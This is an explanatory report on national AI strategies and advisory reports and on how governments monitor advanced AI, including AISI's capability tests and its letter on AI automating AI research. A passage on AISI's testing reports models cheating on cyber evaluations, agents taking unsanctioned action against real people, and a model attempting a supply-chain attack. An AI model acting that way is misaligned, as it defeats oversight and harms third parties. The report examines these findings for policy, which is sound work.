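# National AI strategies: what they advise governments to do to prepare for advanced AI, and how far the advice has been followed

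## The strategies and advisory reports, and what they ask governments to do

A national AI strategy sets out a government's aims and planned actions on artificial intelligence. An advisory report is a set of recommendations that experts, a commission or a parliamentary committee write for a government, and it binds nobody until the government adopts it. Both kinds of document have appeared since 2016. They are easy to confuse because both tend to start with a survey of the technology, followed by a long list of actions, and ministers sometimes publish an adviser's report with their own foreword. Advisers make recommendations, and a government that promises to act in reply has made a commitment. A requirement exists only once a law or an order obliges an agency to act.

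### Who writes them, and what force they have

An early example is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American executive branch. A subcommittee with officials from 20 departments and agencies drafted the report after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The advice is mostly addressed to the government itself, but four of the 23 recommendations concern private institutions, AI companies, universities and professional societies, which are largely outside federal control. Only one of the 23 has a deadline, for a follow-on study of automation and jobs by the end of 2016.

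The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is an outside adviser's report, although its title suggests a strategy. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and presented it to Parliament in January 2025 as an "independent report". Its 50 recommendations are Clifford's, and the government's promises are in a separate response that, according to Kyle's foreword, it set out the same day.

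Legislators write advisory reports too. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing briefing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence held hearings between June and November 2025 and then made 85 recommendations in a first interim report, according to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. One was to make the committee permanent so that it could provide continuing oversight (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025). The Irish government had already set up an expert advisory council in January 2024, and in February 2025 the council published a six-point paper that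 aimed, among other things, to speed up the adoption of AI (Morris, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council provides recommendations to Irish Government*, 2025).

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is closer to government policy. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. In January, President Trump had ordered officials to produce a plan within 180 days, but his order did not make the plan's contents binding. Analysts at CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, noted at the time that the plan's key measures were only proposals and were limited to the tools available to the federal government.

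*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is a full strategy because the promises in it are the government's own, although they are not law. Nearly all of them take the form "Canada will". Ministers drew on more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts.

| Document | Date | Author | Recommendations or actions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (US) | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | 23 | None: advice, mostly to federal agencies |
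| House AI Task Force report (US) | December 2024 | Bipartisan group of House members | 89 | None: Congress would have to pass bills |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan (UK) | January 2025 | Matt Clifford, for the UK Government | 50 | None until the government accepts them |
| America's AI Action Plan (US) | July 2025 | Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, for the White House | Counted as 103 | Presidential policy: binds agencies only through separate orders, rules or laws |
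| First Interim Report (Ireland) | December 2025 | Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 85 | None: advice from parliament to the government |
| Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | June 2026 | Government of Canada | About 55 "key actions", unnumbered | Government commitments: many still need money or legislation |

The number of recommendations in a report is a poor guide to its ambition. Clifford's recommendation 36 contains a new career stream for technical senior civil servants, a pay benchmark and a recruitment test, while his recommendation 30 is only that the government should "consider" the institutional landscape. Another author could have split recommendation 36 into three and omitted recommendation 30. Anyone measuring how much of a plan a government has carried out has to decide first which items to split and which to leave out.

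### From advice to delivery

A recommendation can stall at any of several steps before it becomes a working programme. An adviser proposes it, and the government accepts it fully or in part. A minister or agency then commits to something specific, ideally with a responsible body, a deadline and a budget. If agencies or companies must comply, the government has to issue an order or the legislature has to pass a law. The legislature also has to approve the funding, and an agency then has to carry out the work.

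The National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give American researchers access to computing power and data, went through most of these stages, though not in that order. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee traces it to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect in January 2021 and directed the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, to set up a task force on whether such a resource was feasible. The foundation launched a pilot in 2024. Much of the advice came after that. In December 2024 the House task force recommended wider access to computing power for researchers, and in July 2025 America's AI Action Plan recommended laying the groundwork for a lasting version of the pilot. The foundation then announced an operations centre for it. In January 2026 the resource still had no statute of its own. The committee had approved a bill to establish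 it formally, the CREATE AI Act, in 2024, but that Congress ended before the bill became law, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Even a statute would not guarantee funding, because Congress authorises programmes and votes their annual budgets separately.

Where a president already has the power to act, advice can become policy within a day. America's AI Action Plan recommended new purchasing guidelines under which the government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day, along with two others, on permits for data centres and on exports of American AI. The export order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an export programme. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it.

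Legislation is slower and tends to reopen the argument. A government that accepts the advice to regulate can still face a dispute over whether its bill does what the advisers intended. By May 2026 the Irish government had published a General Scheme, the outline that precedes a full bill, for a law regulating AI. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission then warned a parliamentary committee that the scheme risked creating an oversight framework without enough independence (IHREC, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026).

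The promises in Canada's strategy are at different stages, so readers need to check how far each one has got. Some of the funding, such as C$50 million over five years to modernise the national job-matching service, comes from the 2025 budget. Other funding is newer, including C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government also promised to introduce online safety laws, which parliament would then have to pass. The pledge to "work on AI transparency" has no date or funding attached, so it is hard to tell what would count as breaking it.

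### Tasks that the documents share

Much of the advice concerns the same five tasks: following AI research, preparing for serious incidents, putting safeguards on the state's own use of AI, recruiting and training staff, and planning for changes in employment. The documents cover some of these tasks at greater length than others.

Nearly every document advised the government to learn more about where AI was heading. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council recommended that its own subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that companies warn the government when a milestone was near. Clifford proposed a cross-government team to scan for new capabilities, mainly to find uses for them in public services. The 2025 American plan focused on security. It called for intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects and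 for the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Canada assigned its AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks.

Government staffing and employment come up just as regularly. The 2016 council wanted technical experts to have "seats at the table" when agencies set rules for products that contain AI. Clifford recommended that the government benchmark its pay for AI roles to at least 75% of the private-sector rate. The White House plan includes a drive to recruit leading AI researchers into federal agencies, and Canada's strategy includes a fellowship to bring technical talent into government. On employment, most of the advice is to train people and monitor the labour market. The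 American advice was that agencies should keep evaluating what AI does to jobs, and the Canadian government will use a measurement programme at its statistics office for the same purpose. Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the Irish committee, made readiness for shifts in employment the headline of his article in The Journal on its findings, *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI*.

Incidents get much less coverage. The American plan of 2025 has a section on them, which would have the federal cybersecurity agency change its response playbooks so that an agency's security chief must consult its chief AI officer during an incident. Canada's ministers mentioned monitoring and reporting AI incidents but did not make it a separate key action. None of Clifford's 50 recommendations concerns what the state should do after an AI system has caused serious harm. The closest are his proposals to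 keep funding the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, and to invest in tools that check whether AI products work as their makers claim.

Safeguards on government use fall somewhere in between. The council made the clearest early statement in 2016, when it said that agencies using AI in consequential decisions about individuals should take extra care to verify that it is effective and fair, and should look for similar evidence when they give states and cities money to buy such systems. Canada has committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for meaningful decisions. Clifford wrote far more about getting AI into public services quickly than about checking it once it is there.

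### Where they differ

The strategies differ most sharply in their goals for preparation. The White House's goal in 2025 was, in the opening words of its plan's full title, "Winning the Race". The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Clifford's aim was economic. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier and a new state unit to invest in them. Canada's ministers put protecting citizens ahead of growth and sovereignty.

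That ordering is less of a contrast than it looks, because Canada treats safety partly as a means to adoption. The Government of Canada reported that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and that half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity. It concluded that people will not use what they do not trust, and set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. In Ireland, Byrne made the related argument that regulation and innovation complement each other. None of these governments is proposing to hold the technology back.

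The strategies differ more clearly on regulation. America's AI Action Plan called for a government-wide search for rules that hinder AI development, and suggested that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal funds. Clifford wanted every regulator to publish each year how it had enabled AI-driven growth. If that failed, he suggested a central body that could license pilot products despite a sector's rules. But he also wanted Britain to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. Canada's government, by contrast, committed to new privacy and online safety laws.

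The advice also differs in its time horizon. CSET found that the American plan focused largely on near-term actions, but did not count this as a fault, since many of them came from the more than 10,000 responses to a public consultation. Clifford looked further ahead and argued that, although nobody can say what AI will look like in ten years, the risks of investing and preparing too little seem much greater than the risks of doing too much. If progress slows, he reasoned, the country still benefits from today's systems, but if it continues, others will make the decisions if the country has no stake in advanced AI. This is a reasonable argument for spending money on computers and companies, but it is much less help to an official deciding how much to spend on precautions that are useful only if something goes wrong.

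### AGI and "advanced AI"

The National Science and Technology Council defined General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a notional future system with apparently intelligent behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A common definition today is somewhat looser, requiring only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, but noted that individual forecasts ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In a covering letter, two White House officials called broadly human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years (before 2036).

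The council concluded that fears about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund research on the longer-term ones.

This argument depends on how long governments have to prepare. If they have decades, the two sets of policies probably do coincide, since a government can build up expertise on small problems and apply it later to large ones. With only a few years, the policies would differ, because a government that took the fears seriously would want, for example, an emergency plan for a system that its developers could no longer control, while a government that dismissed them would see no reason to pay for one. Independent experts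 have since proposed preparedness plans for the shorter timetable.

Clifford and the Canadian government wrote of "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" and didn't use the term AGI. The White House plan has a section on the risks of "frontier models". Advanced AI is a broader term than AGI. It covers systems at least as capable as the best of their time, including possible ones that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. A government can put off planning for AGI by judging that threshold remote. What counts as "advanced" changes as the technology improves, so a promise to guard against advanced AI applies to whatever the best systems can do this year, but it doesn't commit anyone to think about the systems that might follow.

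The systems have changed a great deal in the meantime. In 2016 the council gave image recognition as its example of surprising progress. The best error rate on a popular test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with 5% for people. In January 2025 Clifford wrote that AI increasingly matched or surpassed humans across a range of tasks, and that developers had trained 2024's frontier models with 10,000 times the computing power used for 2019's. He expected agents, which can reason, plan and act to achieve a given objective, to arrive very soon. They are now in everyday use. In June 2026 the Government of Canada said that adoption of agents was growing and promised all post-secondary students access to one. It also promised, in the same document, to work with frontier AI companies to protect citizens and critical systems from the cyber and national security threats that advanced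 AI poses.

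## Tracking AI research and capabilities

To guard against advanced AI, a government has to keep track of what the best systems can do as they improve. Britain's AISI now publishes its test results and briefs the prime minister, and the American centre, CAISI, works on a smaller scale. Advisers have written much less about how a government should respond to alarming results.

### From milestones to monitoring

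In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council advised that its subcommittee revise the list of AI milestones as expert opinion changed and report "regularly" to senior officials, but it did not specify how often.

At the council's workshops, researchers suggested signs that AGI might be getting closer. Some proposed success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing the full range of household cleaning as well as a person. Others proposed a single method that could handle problems that at the time required several. A third group proposed overcoming specific technical obstacles, most often transfer learning, where a model applies what it learned on one task to another. For instance, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to write Russian poetry much more quickly.

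Language models passed that last test years ago, and a single model now does work that needed many separate methods in 2016. An official who kept the council's list up to date would have noticed both changes but could only have reported them, because the council attached no action to any milestone.

The council doubted long-range forecasts. It cited one review in which technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin tosses, and another of 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which expected AGI within 20 years. It had more trust in methods an agency could repeat, such as surveys of researchers, prediction markets and the analysis of trends in papers and patents. In 2016 most basic research came from universities and companies that regularly published their findings, but the council warned that monitoring might become harder if competition made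 the companies secretive.

Five years later, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build a more permanent capacity of their own to monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They thought governments relied too much on convening experts whenever a question came up, which was slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to show changes.

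Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed better for some genders and skin types than for others. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Whittlestone and Clark regarded both as periodic audits. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products and a new version may fail a test that an earlier one passed.

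Much of their list concerned ordinary AI products: their bias and reliability, how fast each sector was adopting AI, and which countries led in which fields. For more powerful systems, they suggested tracking who was using large amounts of computing power, since models developed with more of it tend to have more potential for both benefit and harm. The people they thanked for comments included Matt Clifford, who later proposed the scanning team for Britain.

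*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives monitoring a narrower purpose. It argues that governments need to know when to restrain development, and to know this before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system or one that can automate AI research. It therefore recommends laws that require developers to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and that protect whistleblowing employees, which a government would not need if it only wanted to know how competitive its industry was.

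### Choosing indicators and getting access

Once a government has settled on a purpose, it has to choose what to measure. The earliest signs usually come from inputs such as computing power, spending and data. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that these can change before test scores do, but inputs reveal little about what the finished model will be able to do. Public benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, cost little to follow. But according to *The Closing Window*, they often miss important capabilities, and the work of identifying which threats to test for is still at an early stage. Purpose-built tests measure dangerous skills more directly but cost more. Records of actual harm are the most concrete evidence but become available last.

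Some fields are expensive to measure by any method. Whittlestone and Clark gave the example of robotics, where physical conditions vary between laboratories and hardware breaks during testing. They suggested that governments might develop better ways to test robots, as Amazon had tried to do with an annual competition from 2015 to 2017. They believed Amazon gave up because progress was slower than it had hoped.

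How much access a government needs depends largely on which indicators it tracks. Anyone can count research papers or buy a product and test it. Whittlestone and Clark deliberately limited their proposal to measures like these, stating in a footnote that they did not want governments to get privileged access to companies' internal information. Their approach needs no new law and puts no trade secrets at risk, but it works only if the products on sale are close to the best that companies have.

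According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026, companies increasingly use their most powerful models in their own laboratories for months before release, and may never release some of them. Officials and independent researchers may therefore learn what AI can do only after a long delay. The National Science and Technology Council feared something similar in 2016, but companies are now withholding whole systems as well as research findings.

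AISI deals with the problem through voluntary agreements. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies deployed them, and AISI has published the results. The arrangement still works at least some of the time. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. But the spokesperson was answering questions after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

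If a company can refuse, the government may not see the model it most needs to see. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. AISI, however, said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wanted to contribute its expertise to a shared effort on standards.

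Under a voluntary approach, companies that trust an institute may give it more information than a statute would require. Some of the most useful evidence in AISI's November letter came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of their own work. But a legal duty to report would at least cover companies that have stopped cooperating. A law could set a minimum and leave the rest to voluntary agreement.

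### What AISI tests

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and narrowed its public remit in February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, who announced the new name, said the institute's work would not change. But the remit leaves out much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure.

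In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the results, and AISI added estimates in 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (2023) | About 50% (2025) |
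| Success on hour-long software tasks | Under 5% (2023) | Over 40% (2025) |
| Time AISI's testers took to find a general way round a model's safety rules | Minutes | Several hours, one model generation later |
| Doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models complete | 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) |
| Lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

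The third row shows a roughly 40-fold improvement, although AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The doubling time has attracted the most attention, and how it was estimated is worth understanding because so much depends on it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the calculation. The institute uses a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and uses the success rates to estimate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was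 16 minutes. Finally, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

If the starting length is *h*₀ and the doubling time is *T* months, the length after *t* months is *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). The length multiplies by about 2.8 each year if the doubling time is 8 months, and by about 5.9 if it is 4.7 months. Growing from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day, a 30-fold increase, would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster.

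It took about seven months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in spring 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it cautioned against treating its curve as a prediction or a law. An official who had made plans in November 2025 around the eight-month figure would have needed to revise them by February and again by May, which is a strong argument for continuous monitoring over occasional reports.

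The exact rate of growth is uncertain, but the upward trend is hardly in doubt. AISI has only six long tasks and few timings of human experts on them. Its trend is also based on a handful of models, although leaving out any one of them shifts the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0. The strongest support comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering with different tasks. Its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

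The bigger difficulty is that models are becoming too capable for the test. The token limit understates what they can do, but AISI keeps it partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI also uses harder exercises called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range has active defenders, so these results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank.

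AISI's comparison of open and closed models may be more useful to an official planning a budget. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it or restore safeguards that a user removes. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on the cyber ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about five months behind on the narrow tasks. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed Claude models.

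AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new ability to attack networks, defenders may have four to seven months before criminals can download a model with a similar ability. A hospital system or an energy regulator can plan around that interval, but it is a rough guide because AISI doesn't know whether open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview's large jump in capability.

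Testing AI models also carries risks. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes raw success rates harder to interpret. During another evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on. The institute has since tightened the security of its test systems. Any government that wants to copy the British approach will have to pay for containing the models it tests as well as for researchers.

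### The American centre and shared monitoring

CAISI, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, does similar work with much less money. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, put its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. Britain's latest Budget provided another £500 million for a group of purposes that includes testing frontier AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Most of the other purposes concern cyber defence, and the announcement did not give AISI's share.

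The two centres agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This work follows the 2016 advice to watch other countries. It is fairly easy when foreign developers release their models, but testing centres are of little use for tracking unreleased ones. For those, governments have to rely on intelligence agencies, as America's AI Action Plan proposed.

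Smaller countries can rely partly on shared work. AISI coordinated an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the report later became the *International AI Safety Report*. It covers AI progress, risks and expert disagreements. AISI also belongs to an international network of bodies that compare evaluation methods, which met in Seoul in 2026. Such a report saves a government the cost of its own laboratory, but it dates quickly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year, a year-old figure is far too low.

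### The letter to the prime minister

Whittlestone and Clark thought monitoring was most likely to fail because a government would set up a measurement body with poor connections to decision-makers. They recommended starting with small projects that a particular part of government had asked for. AISI has better connections than that. It belongs to a ministry, and after becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham gave the minister for AI safety, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. In late November the institute's findings went straight to Burnham.

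Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, set out the institute's concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter dated 29 November. Burnham quoted from it before a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon.

The letter was about the use of AI to build AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, released at the same time, describes a feedback loop in which more capable systems do more research and the research produces more capable systems. AISI calls this loop recursive self-improvement when no human needs to intervene. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The letter warned that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,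 calls for global action*.

The evidence came from three years of AISI's own research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations had shared. Inc. Russia reported the main figures. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from below 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that each day did work equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

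These are large changes in a short time, but much of the data comes from the companies' internal assessments, as the letter acknowledged. Hours of agent work also measure only quantity, and six days of agents' work may not be worth six days of a researcher's. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or new training data, or because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

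They also hedged their central conclusion, saying they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They sounded surer that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The second claim matters more for policy, because it holds whether or not AI soon starts to improve itself. Partial automation of AI research is enough to cause trouble. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those miss may carry over into the next generation of models.

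Burnham's response was mainly diplomatic. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Downing Street listed four principles for it: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said the institute would soon publish details of proposed international standards. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He asked companies to be transparent, but placed no new legal duty on them to disclose what their models could do.

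The letter was only one of several likely influences on Burnham's announcement. He had already committed Britain to work on standards for the most capable systems in a speech on 22 September. In the week before the letter, a cyberattack had forced part of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI was involved. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. Still, he could quote the letter's conclusion along with its stated uncertainty, and the public could read the letter within hours. Few monitoring bodies can trace an announcement so directly to one of their findings.

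Washington would have received the same finding differently. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV. CAISI can run many of the same tests as AISI, but good measurements cannot make a government want precautions that its leader has dismissed.

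### Deciding in advance what a finding should trigger

Burnham and his advisers had to work out a response after the letter arrived. A government can instead decide in advance which results will trigger which actions. The usual reason to do so is speed, but recursive self-improvement adds a more specific one. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a summary of reporting by Politico, the letter warned that signs of it may become available only once the process has begun. A government that waits for clear proof would then have to plan while the process is under way.

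Neither the 2016 recommendations nor Whittlestone and Clark's proposal specified findings that would trigger government action. The proposal treated early warning mainly as a prompt for further thought. AISI published its doubling times without naming a value at which the government would act. According to the department's summary, the *Trends Report* was not intended to make policy recommendations. Leaving recommendations to others protects the institute's scientific reputation, but it works only if someone else is writing them.

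The letter's figures show how a trigger might work. Suppose that in February 2026 the British government had adopted a rule: once AI systems did most of the work in 10% of a developer's research tasks, the developer had to give AISI a full account of how it was checking that work. Anthropic's share rose from below 1% that month to 26% by August. The duty would have applied to Anthropic at some point between those dates, at least three months before the letter, without anyone first having to agree on whether AI was about to escape human control.

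One objection is that developers measure this share themselves and could define "research task" in a way that keeps the number low. Tests run by AISI avoid that problem, but models cheat on them and reach the top of the scale within months. AISI has warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. A threshold in the wrong place could impose heavy burdens for no benefit, or reassure ministers while a danger they weren't monitoring grew.

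These objections apply most strongly to triggers that would automatically stop a company's work. They are much weaker against a trigger that only requires someone to look at the issue and respond, such as one obliging a minister to reply publicly to AISI within 30 days. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of officials' time. Governments could start with several such modest triggers and keep severe measures for cases where different indicators agree.

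Developers currently set most of their own limits. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. According to Inc. Russia, AISI said in its letter that companies decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to those limits. The institute plans to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. Thresholds would fit well in these standards, but compliance will be voluntary.

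## Preparing for serious AI incidents and much more capable systems

Even if a government knows what the best AI systems can do, it still has to decide how it would cope if one caused serious harm or a far more capable one arrived. Official strategies contain little on either problem. Independent experts have written the more detailed plans. Most of the British and American measures to address these problems date from the second half of 2026.

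### How far official plans look ahead

Politicians now talk about human-level AI, but few have planned for it. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that she now expected this in 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which quotes her, found that the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan mentions AGI, but that responsibility for European AI policy is split among several directorates and 27 member states, with limited coordination among them.

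Canadian officials have looked further ahead than their government's strategy, which does not mention AGI. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030. These ranged from the mildest, in which AI stalled at roughly its current level, to the worst, in which one or more superintelligent systems escaped human control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concluded that governments must start preparing for the possibility that someone develops AGI or superintelligence within five years.

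In July 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for officials to test their policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The scenarios can help officials find weak policies, which ministers would then have to change.

### Three independent plans

Negele and colleagues reviewed expert forecasts for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. They also checked whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms was likely to stop progress. They judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that a country that used it well might grow much faster than its rivals and gain new military capabilities. They considered Europe poorly placed because its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, it hosted about 5% of the world's AI computing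 power, and the EU's AI Office had fewer resources for following frontier research than Britain's AISI.

They recommend that the Commission President order a further report, an "AGI Preparedness Report", on how Europe can gain economically from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions can adapt, and how it can help keep the world stable. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, along with a small team on salaries that might be several times the normal EU scale. The team would have six months and would present its findings to national leaders at the European Council.

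Negele and colleagues called for a report on AGI modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They anticipated the objection that a report seems an odd response to an urgent problem, and acknowledged that the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations (11.2%) after a year. They gave three reasons for commissioning one anyway. First, mistakes would be very expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed direction. Second, AGI would affect so many policy areas that separate ministries could work against each other. Third, technical details, such as whether companies use their computing power to train models or to run them, change which policies make sense.

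These are good reasons to think before building data centres, but weaker reasons to delay an emergency contact list or a backup for a payments system, which a government needs under almost any forecast. The Commission has meanwhile taken narrower steps. Its AI Office held the first meeting of an expert forum on frontier AI in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. In July the Commission adopted nine measures on AI and cybersecurity, without new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

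*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) sets out a plan, with recommendations for the EU and its member states and a second volume of implementation details for their staff. Experts wrote it between May and September 2026 in a personal capacity, without funding from any company, government or EU institution. According to AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), the strategy followed "Europe 2031", a widely read scenario from June in which Europe risks losing its economic and political weight within a few years.

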